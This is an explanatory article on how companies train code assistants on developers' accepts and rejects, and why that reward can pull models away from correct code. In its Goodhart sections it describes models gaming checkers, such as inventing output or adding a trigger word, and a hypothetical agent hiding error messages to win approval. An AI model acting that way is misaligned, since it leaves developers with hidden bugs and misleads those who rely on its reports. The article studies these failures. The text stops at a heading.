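# How training code assistants on user acceptance can pull them away from correct code

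## What does it mean when a developer accepts a suggestion?

Code assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor suggest code to software developers, who decide what to do with each suggestion. The suggestions come from a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and source code to predict what comes next. The companies that make these tools record developers' decisions, and some use the records to choose between models or train new ones. These records are plentiful, cost almost nothing to collect, and come from people doing real work. But companies want their assistants to produce correct and useful code, and the records show only what developers did when the code appeared.

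Acceptance is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure, in this case correct and useful code. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes the target. A closely related problem in machine learning is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward during training in a way its designers did not intend. If the reward comes from users' approval, training can lead to sycophancy, which means telling or giving users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them.

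Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and fellow engineers at GitHub pointed out in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) that an assistant could cut each suggestion in half and offer the halves one after the other. One acceptance would probably become two, with hardly any extra rejections. The share of accepted suggestions would rise, but the developer would be no better off, and perhaps worse. How far acceptance can rise without helping the developer depends on how closely acceptance and usefulness are related.

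### What the developer sees and what the tool records

The simplest kind of suggestion is the inline completion. When the developer pauses while typing, grey text appears after the cursor, offering anything from the rest of a line to a whole function. Pressing Tab inserts it into the file, while pressing Escape or typing something else rejects it. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes the log that Copilot kept in August 2022. For each event, the log stored the time, the action, the suggestion and the prompt (the stretch of code sent to the model). It stored nothing about what the developer was doing between events, so someone who spotted a bug in a suggestion left the same entry as someone who kept typing without looking at it.

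Accepting other kinds of suggestions involves a different decision. An assistant can propose an edit to existing code, showing the old and new lines, or answer a question in a chat window with blocks of code to copy or insert. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and makes edits over many steps on its own. The developer then gets a diff, which lists the lines the agent added and removed and may span many files, so a single approval can cover far more code than a Tab press.

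According to its current Copilot documentation, GitHub counts an acceptance whenever a developer uses a button to apply a code block to a file, insert it at the cursor, insert it into the terminal or copy it. Copying the same block with Ctrl+C does not count. GitHub excludes the agent's edits from its count of suggested lines and reports them separately, as lines that the agent added or deleted automatically. A team that moves from completions to agents may therefore produce more code with AI while its acceptance figures cover less of that code.

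What a company can learn also depends on how long it tracks a suggestion after the developer accepts it. Ziegler and colleagues checked how much accepted code stayed in the file. Over about four weeks in early 2022, the average developer in their sample had 13,085 opportunities to receive a Copilot suggestion. Copilot showed 1,872 suggestions, and the developer accepted 504. Of those, 329 were still in the file unchanged after 30 seconds, and 241 after ten minutes. Including lightly edited suggestions, 382 remained after ten minutes.

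Such a log gives three ratios. The shown rate is how often the assistant displays a suggestion when it could. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown, here about 27%. Retention is how much of the accepted code remains some time later. In this sample, developers had changed or deleted roughly half of the accepted suggestions within ten minutes, so many of these acceptances were an early step in the work rather than a final judgment on the code.

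### Accepting before checking

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied what programmers do before and after accepting a suggestion. They had 21 programmers at Microsoft use Copilot on a coding task for up to 20 minutes. Eleven had never used Copilot before. Right after the task, each programmer watched a recording of the session and labelled each segment with one of twelve states, such as checking a suggestion, writing new code, or thinking about what to write next. This produced 3,137 labels.

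One of the states was "deferring thought", in which the programmer accepts a suggestion without fully checking it and means to check it later. The labels included 61 cases. Programmers had sensible reasons to do this. Suggestions appear in grey text without syntax colouring, which makes them harder to read than code already in the file. Copilot also sometimes offered a class or function one line at a time, and a line could refer to a method Copilot had not yet proposed, so the programmer could not judge the first line until the rest had arrived. Length does not seem to have been the cause, since the suggestions people deferred were about as long as those they checked first.

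The programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted in this way, against 18% of those they had checked beforehand. When they deferred checking, the median time between a suggestion appearing and being accepted was about two seconds. When Mozannar and colleagues included the checking done after acceptance, the median rose to about six and a half seconds and the mean rose from 3 to 15. They concluded that deferral inflates acceptance rates, and recommended counting the accepted suggestions that survive for some period, such as ten minutes.

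Whether programmers accepted a suggestion also depended heavily on what they were doing when it appeared. They accepted 80% of suggestions while they were checking them, 12% while they were thinking about what to write next and 7% while they were writing new code. Even a good completion had little chance of being accepted in the last two situations.

In their later work on when to show suggestions, Mozannar and colleagues used the same sessions, with 1,096 suggestions, to test how well a model could predict acceptance. They trained it on all but one of the programmers and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each programmer. The model was right 61.9% of the time when given only the code and the log, and 83.6% of the time when also given the programmers' own labels.

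Part of that gap comes from the labels themselves. "Deferring thought" means accepting without a full check, so that label already implies acceptance, and the programmers chose their labels while watching a recording that showed what they had done. The lower figure is also weaker than it sounds. The participants accepted about a third of the suggestions they saw, so a rule that always predicted rejection would have been right about 66% of the time. On this small sample, the code and the log together helped very little in predicting which suggestions a programmer would accept. The exact size of the gap is doubtful, but its direction fits the other results in showing that acceptance depends partly on the person and the moment.

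*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this with much larger and newer data, 66,329 interactions from a large technology company. Developers tended to accept more suggestions if they had accepted more in the past and if acceptance was already common in the project. Acceptance also tended to be higher after longer gaps between suggestions, with less code before the cursor, and in older versions of the editor. None of these features describes the suggested code, although the editor version partly indicates which version of the model produced it. A predictor built from features of this kind, all available before the developer saw the suggestion, was right 92% of the time on a balanced set of accepted and rejected suggestions.

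Developers also accept suggestions for more ordinary reasons. Fixing a wrong suggestion may be quicker than writing the line from scratch. GitHub reported in *Research* (2022), its public summary of the Copilot survey, that developers did not much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a suitable starting point. A developer may also accept a line to save typing or because it looks like code they have used before, and none of these reasons requires the code to be correct.

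Rejections are just as hard to interpret. In *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) give the example of a suggestion that has the wrong arguments but contains the function name a developer was trying to remember. The developer rejects the suggestion but still gets the name from it. They distinguish two plausible reasons for a rejection: the model could not produce a good suggestion, or the developer did not want one just then. They expect the two to overlap a good deal. If a log records only "reject", both kinds of rejection count against the suggestion.

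### How acceptance rate became the industry's measure

Researchers had tracked accepted completions before Copilot, often calling the measure click-through rate, a term borrowed from advertising. A study by Ziegler and colleagues gave this measure its standing. GitHub wanted to know whether Copilot made people more productive but had no direct way to measure that, so its researchers emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were trying the free preview and matched 2,047 replies to usage logs. Respondents rated their agreement with twelve statements, including that they completed tasks faster, felt less frustrated and wrote better code with Copilot. The researchers averaged the answers into one score and compared it with everything in the logs.

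Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the answers, at 0.24. This is a real but weak link, since 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the answers that acceptance rate accounts for, about 6%.

The result surprised the researchers, who had expected retention to do better, reasoning that code someone accepts and then deletes has wasted their time twice. Yet the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with perceived productivity. The researchers explained this by arguing that a rough template can help more than a flawless but obvious line. In their appendix, however, they divided the number of suggestions that survived thirty seconds with light edits by the number shown instead of the number accepted. This measure had a correlation of 0.23, nearly as high as that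 of a measure that ignored retention.

Ziegler and colleagues cautioned that perceived productivity is not necessarily actual productivity. They recommended using acceptance rate for tasks such as comparing small changes to a model, but did not recommend it as the only criterion of quality.

Later publications used acceptance rate less carefully. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), an economic study that GitHub published, described developers' statements about productivity as "closely tied" to acceptance rate and treated the rate's rise over time as strong evidence of Copilot's value. The trade-press account, ITPro's *GitHub*, reports an average rate of 30% across 934,533 users, rising from 28.9% in the first three months of use to nearly 34% by the sixth. Developers with the least activity on GitHub accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most experienced 26.2%, which ITPro took to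 mean that beginners gain most. These figures have other possible explanations, and acceptance rate alone can't distinguish between them. The rate would also rise with use if people learned when to expect a good suggestion, or if they grew used to the tool and checked less. Beginners would also accept more suggestions if they recognised fewer mistakes.

By then, companies routinely used acceptance rate to judge the code assistants they bought. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a rollout to more than 400 developers by acceptance rate (33%) and satisfaction score (72%). *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), a company study of an in-house assistant, includes a chart of acceptance rising from 4.7% to 38% over six months, captioned as a demonstration of sustained quality. GitHub's customer guidance, *About Copilot usage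 metrics*, still says that a high acceptance rate for inline suggestions shows that the suggestions are "relevant and useful".

### When liking, accepting and performing come apart

All of this rests on a link between accepting suggestions and feeling productive. Testing whether either goes with getting more done requires a timed experiment. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports one with 243 participants, most of them computer science students. They had 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could, either without a model or with one of seven models, through inline completion or chat. The models are long out of date, but the comparison between measures is still useful. The results below are for the three model types that came in both forms.

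| Model type | Inline suggestions accepted | Average time per task, against no assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 78 seconds less |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 64 seconds less |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 10 seconds more |

Participants without an assistant took about 400 seconds per task, and those using the smaller of two CodeLlama models were no faster. People using the larger model, CodeLlama-34b, finished faster than those with the smaller one, even though it had the lowest acceptance rate and the lowest ratings for helpfulness. A company choosing between the two by acceptance rate would have picked the smaller model.

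With around 30 people in each group, the figures are rough. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance (p = 0.19), as could the time saved by using the larger model instead of no assistant (p = 0.12). The times also combine inline and chat users, while the acceptance rates come only from inline users. The comparison between the two models in chat is firmer. Participants were 22.8% faster with the larger one (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). The study is good evidence that acceptance and speed can diverge, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how often this happens.

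Participants in the same study were three to ten times as likely to accept a suggestion when they had requested it with a hotkey as when it appeared automatically, so a company could shift its acceptance rate by changing when suggestions appear, without changing the model. Accepted code from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 also stayed in the file more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, in line with the timings. Retention did worse than acceptance when GitHub compared both with what developers felt, but it did better here when compared with what developers achieved, so GitHub's ranking may owe a good deal to the measure it chose for comparison.

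The feeling of productivity has itself turned out to be an unreliable measure. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in the first half of 2025.

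The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why slower work felt faster. The trial did not test whether developers who accepted more were quicker or slower, so it is not direct evidence about acceptance rate. But it weakens the argument that acceptance must track productivity because it tracks the productivity that developers report.

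The slowdown was not a general result. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects had strict standards, both of which leave an assistant less to add. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a Google trial in which 96 engineers finished a complex task about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error.

It is also out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) gathered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had been in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and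 between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Since the missing tasks are probably those on which AI helps most, METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) stated more firmly that recent models speed developers up materially.

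So the sign of the effect has probably changed since early 2025. It is less clear whether developers have become better at judging its size. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's staff, who knew about the gap between felt and measured speed in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group in the survey.

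## How is acceptance turned into a training reward?

Some companies feed each accept or reject straight into training. Others train the model on something else and use acceptance to decide which version to release. Both methods favour models whose suggestions developers accept, but the first does so much more strongly.

### Rewarding each accept and reject

The most direct method is reinforcement learning (RL), training that makes a model's highly rewarded outputs more likely. Cursor uses it for Tab, the model behind its inline suggestions. Tab runs whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) explains how the company uses developers' responses to train Tab.

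Cursor wanted a high acceptance rate because unwanted suggestions distract people. A smarter model can raise that rate only up to a point. The code so far often contains too little information to predict what the developer will do next, and in those cases the model should make no suggestion.

An older way to do this is with a display filter, a separate model that predicts which suggestions developers will reject and hides them. According to Jain, Parth Thakkar found one in GitHub Copilot in 2022. It calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jain's best guess was that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. Jiang and colleagues built their acceptance predictor for the same purpose.

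A display filter leaves the code model unchanged. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that developers would probably reject. For this it needed a reward, a number for each thing the model does. In Jain's example, Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, its expected reward is:

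0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Since showing nothing earns 0, a model that maximizes its expected reward will make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%. The company can set any other threshold t by giving a reward of 1 − t for an accept and −t for a reject, which makes the expected reward p − t.

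The threshold applies to each suggestion, so a model that shows everything above 25% will have an average acceptance rate higher than 25%, because many suggestions will clear the threshold easily. When the model could make several suggestions, the one with the highest p has the highest expected reward. The formula does not include correctness, which affects the reward only by making developers more likely to press Tab.

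Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another part of the code and suggesting more there. Cursor has not published that formula, and Tab's actual threshold may not be 25%.

### From a reward to a changed model

Cursor uses a policy gradient method to turn these rewards into changes to the model. A policy, in RL, is whatever chooses the actions, here the Tab model. The state s is the developer's code at that moment, and the action a is a particular suggestion or no suggestion. The model gives each action a probability π(a | s, θ), where θ stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If R is the reward for one action and J is the average reward, then:

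∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ]

The left side is the direction of weight change that raises the average reward fastest. On the right, ∇ log π is the direction that makes a particular action more likely, and R determines how far the weights move in that direction. E means the average over developers' situations and the current model's actions.

After a developer accepts a suggestion, the training program changes the model's weights to make that suggestion more likely in similar code. After a rejection, it makes the suggestion less likely, but the change to the weights is a third as large. Three rejections therefore cancel one acceptance, which matches the 25% threshold. Showing nothing never earns a positive reward, but it becomes more likely where rejections make suggestions less likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

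Jain presumes that Tab learns internally to estimate how likely a developer is to accept a suggestion, because the model needs such an estimate to decide when to suggest something. Cursor does not directly train it to make this estimate.

The formula works only with on-policy data, meaning data from the same version of the model that the company is updating. Once the weights change, the recorded suggestions come from an older version. If the old version often suggested a certain comment and the new one rarely does, the old records would give that comment too much influence and contain little about what the new version suggests instead.

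To get fresh data, Cursor has to release each new version to developers and see what they do. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. If requests came in evenly through the day, each cycle would cover 25 to 33 million of them. Jain contrasted this with most other companies, which train on fixed datasets or paid ratings and release a new model every few months. The version that Cursor made its default had a 28% higher acceptance rate than its predecessor, though it made fewer suggestions.

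*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the team behind the RL framework RLinf, describes a public attempt to reproduce the method with a modified version of Continue, an open-source code assistant. If the developer pressed Tab, the assistant recorded an accept. If the developer made another edit or did not press Tab within ten seconds, it recorded a reject. It would therefore record a reject if a developer spent eleven seconds reading a good suggestion.

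The team did not have enough users to test this on real feedback, so a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Training on 3,000 Python examples raised a small model's average score on 1,000 other examples from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a model from the same family with about twenty times as many weights. The experiment shows how quickly a small model can learn to get higher scores from whatever supplies its reward, but it can't show how developers would have responded.

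Another option is to train a second model to predict what developers want and use its predictions as the reward. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) describes such a system at Augment Code, another maker of code assistants. Augment recorded the state of the project and the sequence of developers' text edits, trained a reward model on those records, and then trained its completion model to score well with the reward model. This is close to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chat models on people's ratings.

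A reward model can score suggestions that no developer has seen, so the company doesn't have to release a new version for every update. But the completion model can then learn the reward model's mistakes as well as the developers'. Dong reported that this training improved results on Augment's internal benchmark about as much as doubling the model's size, but did not specify which behaviours counted as approval.

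### Learning from responses to an agent

Composer is the model Cursor developed for its coding agent. An agent's work is harder to turn into a reward than a completion is, because one request can lead to hundreds of actions, and the developer may respond only to the final result.

Most of Composer's training takes place without users. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated Cursor sessions in which the model attempts each task several times. It earns rewards for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice. Other rewards cover coding style and communication, and penalties discourage habits such as leaving items on its own to-do list unfinished.

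These simulations reproduce a developer's computer much better than they reproduce the developer. Cursor therefore adds what it calls real-time RL, in which the rewards come from people using the product. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in March 2026:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer through Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model for the developer.
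2. Cursor's software records how developers respond and converts their responses into rewards. Each cycle uses billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.
3. The training program calculates from these rewards how to adjust all the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version for significant regressions. One of its tests is CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
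5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. Jackson and colleagues noted that the rewards are noisy even with such data, and that each update needs a large batch of interactions to make progress. They warned that older data would also make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

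The tests in the fourth step give Cursor a check that does not depend on developers' approval. But a test for significant regressions can miss a small decline, and small declines could add up over many releases. Cursor has not reported that this happened.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different groups of users get different versions.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
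| Agent's edits that persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, and whether an edit persists is more informative than whether someone pressed a button to accept it. But the figures are hard to interpret because Cursor did not publish the starting rates or margins of error, or explain how long an edit had to persist or how it identified a dissatisfied message. Shorter waits might also have pleased users even if the code was no better. And a developer who has not noticed a bug will keep the edit and have no reason to complain.

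Live training has practical limits, which Federico Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov discussed in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a 2026 podcast interview. Cassano led the research on Composer 2, and Dzhulgakov works at Fireworks AI, which provided computing infrastructure for the training. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training program can compare the attempts. A real user sees only one attempt, so it's harder to tell whether the model did well or the task was easy. A bad attempt also annoys the customer, whereas in a simulation it just wastes some computing time.

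Cassano added that nobody would give feedback on a model that was too poor to use. The model has to learn to reason and use tools in simulations before live training can refine it, and Dzhulgakov called the live stage the "cherry on top". Live training can still change how the model behaves. At one point Composer learned from its live rewards to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and it kept doing so until Cursor corrected the reward.

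Jackson and colleagues wrote that most interactions were still short and that Composer usually received a response within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expected feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but each response would be about a complete piece of work, which should make it more informative.

### Choosing which model to release

GitHub took a less direct approach with next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that predicts the next change a developer will make to existing code. GitHub wrote in November 2025 that it first trained the model on pull requests, which are finished sets of changes that developers submit for review. The model became too cautious and often did nothing, partly because pull requests leave out the unfinished steps that led to them. GitHub then recorded volunteer employees editing code and trained the model to imitate them.

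GitHub then trained the model with RL, using rewards from a grader, a language model that scores another model's outputs against written criteria. The criteria cover whether an edit is correct and whether the developer will find the displayed changes easy to read. Staff regularly examine the model's outputs and update the criteria when they find new kinds of unhelpful edit. In this account, the reward does not come from developers' accepts and rejects.

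GitHub uses acceptance to help decide which models to release. The company trains dozens of candidate models a month and first tries them on a set of test cases. Engineers at GitHub and Microsoft then use the models in their daily work. GitHub gives the most promising candidates to a small share of users in an A/B test and compares how often developers accept suggestions, how often they hide them, and how quickly the suggestions arrive.

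GitHub's April and May 2025 releases raised the acceptance rate by 10.0% and 23.2%. Over the summer, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates and found none good enough to replace the May model. The model it released in November had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate than the one then in use. If these are relative changes and each gain lasted, acceptance rose by about 71% over the three releases.

A company that trains thirty models and releases the one with the highest acceptance rate is also optimizing for acceptance. It takes fewer and larger steps than RL, which makes many small changes to one model in the direction of higher reward.

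Suppose a team releases whichever of thirty candidate models has the highest acceptance rate, and the rates follow a bell curve. The winner will, on average, be about two standard deviations above the mean. If half the variation comes from the quality of the code and the other half, independently, from something else that makes developers accept, such as shorter suggestions, then on average half of the winner's advantage will come from that other feature. The released model will therefore tend to make shorter suggestions even if no one rewarded them directly.

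This puts weaker pressure on models to win acceptance than direct training does. Picking one model out of thirty gives at most about five bits of information, equivalent to five yes-or-no answers, while a single Tab cycle can draw on millions of responses. GitHub also looks at other measures and can choose only among models that its grader has already shaped. But it repeats the process with each release, and the effects can build up if engineers base new candidates on the previous winner.

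Developers' responses can also influence training through the choice of tasks. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about how Cursor trains its models, Robinson (2026) explained that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to find where Composer does badly. Its engineers can then write new tests and training tasks. In one type of task, they remove a feature from a working codebase and reward the model if its replacement passes the original tests. Ratings used this way affect what the model practises, but its reward depends on passing the tests.

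Companies can also define success differently. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* describes how the company trained the completion model for its Windsurf editor with RL and checked the result in A/B tests. The goal was to increase the total amount of code that developers accept while holding the frequency of predictions constant. Cognition did not explain whether it used developers' accepts and rejects directly in the reward or only to guide its choice of reward.

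### What the companies have not disclosed

In March 2026, GitHub announced that from April 24 it would train on data from users of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. The data includes suggestions that users accept or modify, as well as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Business and Enterprise customers are not affected. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees, and it cited higher acceptance rates in several programming languages as evidence that this had improved its models.

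GitHub did not explain how it would use the data. It could use acceptance as a reward, or train the model to imitate accepted suggestions. If the suggestions come from the current model, imitating the accepted ones has the same effect as the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for an accept and 0 for everything else. Training on the developer's modified version would be different, because the model would learn from the correction.

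Cursor has said less about its rewards than about its training process. When Sequoia's interviewer asked about the reward signal, Cassano declined to describe it, and later said only that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with what the model produced. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes two changes to the simulated training. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and it gave the model short hints where it had made mistakes. The announcement does not mention rewards from users' responses.

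SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build at the end of November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). The first model the two companies built together was Grok 4.5, which launched in July (Moon, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, 2026). Grok 4.6 followed (Engadget, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). None of these reports mentions rewards from user feedback, so it is unclear whether the Grok models learn from developers' responses as Composer did.

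## Why would optimizing acceptance pull it away from correctness?

An acceptance rate can rise because the assistant writes better code, or because developers accept more of its bad code. To compare the two, let c be the share of shown suggestions that are correct, a1 the chance that a developer accepts a correct one, and a0 the chance that a developer accepts a wrong one. The acceptance rate A is then:

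A = c·a1 + (1 − c)·a0

The first term covers correct suggestions that developers accept, and the second covers false acceptances, where they accept wrong ones. Suppose 60% of suggestions are correct, and developers accept half of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. The table shows two ways training could raise it.

| Hypothetical case | c | a1 | a0 | Acceptance rate | Wrong share of accepted suggestions |
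|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 42% | 29% |
| More suggestions are correct | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 44% | 20% |
| Wrong suggestions are more convincing | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 46% | 35% |

Making wrong suggestions more convincing raises acceptance by twice as much as making more suggestions correct, but it leaves developers with more wrong code. An accept earns the same reward in either case, so training produces whichever change is easier for the model to learn.

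More generally, acceptance rises by a1 − a0 for each unit of c and by 1 − c for each unit of a0. In the example, these rates are 0.2 and 0.4. An assistant that makes fewer mistakes gains less acceptance from making them convincing. If a1 and a0 stay the same, raising c increases acceptance more than raising a0 does once c passes 0.8. But once a0 has risen to 0.4, the gain from extra correctness falls by half, from 0.2 to 0.1. If developers accepted wrong code as readily as correct code, greater correctness would not raise acceptance at all.

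Training can raise a0, the share of wrong suggestions that developers accept, even if developers stay just as careful. Suppose half of the wrong suggestions contain an obvious fault and developers accept 10% of them, while the other half look fine and developers accept 50%. Then a0 is 30%. If training changes the mix so that three quarters of the wrong suggestions look fine, a0 rises to 40%.

### When better code is the easier route

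The argument fails if a0 is hard to raise. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed RL with an unreliable checker, such as a set of tests that passes some wrong programs. Their formula for the average reward is the same as the one for acceptance above. If the checker's error rates stay fixed, the direction of training depends only on J = a1 − a0. For a training method that compares several attempts at the same task, the share of wrong answers, w, changes over time as follows:

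dw/dt = −η · J · w²(1 − w)² / σ

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. w shrinks whenever J is above zero, but more slowly when J is smaller. In the example J is 0.2, so training would keep making the code more correct as long as every wrong suggestion had the same 30% chance of acceptance. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python tasks by adding random errors to the rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

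A model can learn to trigger a checker's errors if they follow a pattern, but not if they are random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word, even if it was wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports the resulting accuracies. Training with an accurate checker produced 85.6% correct answers. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

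Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended largely on how often the model showed the rewarded behaviour before training and whether that behaviour correlated with correct answers. Common behaviours that correlated with wrong answers caused a collapse. Behaviours that correlated with correct answers usually caused a plateau, because the model could earn the reward without improving further. Rare behaviours that correlated with wrong answers died out.

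Even before acceptance training, a code model's mistakes often look like ordinary code, so the training can reinforce many convincing mistakes. But ordinary-looking code is probably correct more often than strange-looking code. If the arithmetic results carry over to code, acceptance training is more likely to stall improvement than to make the model much worse.

An experiment with real code was more reassuring. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short Python tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a replacement set of about a hundred. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, and close to half of the programs they wrongly rewarded in the main experiment contained real bugs. But the two groups ended only 0.2 points apart on new tasks, and the share of wrongly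 rewarded programs did not grow over 400 training steps.

The difference from the arithmetic experiments is probably whether one trick works everywhere. A gap in the tests for one task lets through particular wrong programs for that task, while the word "python" earned a reward on every problem. Gupta and Joshi similarly concluded from the wider literature that whether a model can find and repeat a checker's error matters more than how often the checker makes it. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

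Developers are not automatic checkers, and it is unclear which of these cases they resemble more. They may overlook the same kind of mistake in many places, such as a missing check for empty input, and a model could learn to make that mistake habitually. But a developer who has lost an afternoon to a bad suggestion will probably read the next one more carefully, which lowers a0.

The argument also fails if writing better code is the easiest way to earn acceptance. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by coding agents, models that solved more problems generally hacked less, although the hacking may have moved to harder tasks. This fits a finding in Gupta and Joshi's review that hacking returns most readily when a model has few chances to earn the reward honestly. A strong assistant has many such chances in routine work but few at the limit of its ability.

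### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can pull it away from the goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus noise, choosing a high proxy score also means choosing lucky noise. The earlier example of releasing the most accepted of thirty models was a case of this, with shorter suggestions as the noise. If quality and noise are independent and both follow bell curves, the share of the gain that reflects real quality is:

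Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note that under these conditions the goal still rises whenever the proxy does. The code doesn't get worse, though it is not as good as the company would expect from the score. This result depends on the bell curves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that optimizing the proxy can damage the goal if very large gaps between the two are common enough.

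Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship holds for ordinary outputs but breaks down for extreme ones. In existing code, catching an error and handling it may be a sign of care. A program that catches every error and keeps running will never crash, but it will also hide its bugs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example with three possible outputs. Before training, the worst output appears only 2% of the time, so the reward looks like a good guide to quality. But that output has the highest reward, so strong optimization makes it common.

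Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Careful programmers tend to describe what their functions do and to handle unusual inputs, so descriptions may accompany correct code. But a model that learns to add descriptions has not learned to handle unusual inputs. GitHub's example of cutting each suggestion in half to collect two acceptances is also a case of causal Goodhart.

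Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. If a manager set a target for acceptance rates, developers could meet it by pressing Tab and then deleting the code. If its training rewarded approval, a coding agent could similarly learn to suppress error messages that would make approval less likely. The reward itself gives the agent a goal that differs from the company's, so the agent could do this without being hostile towards the developer.

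### How far a proxy can be pushed

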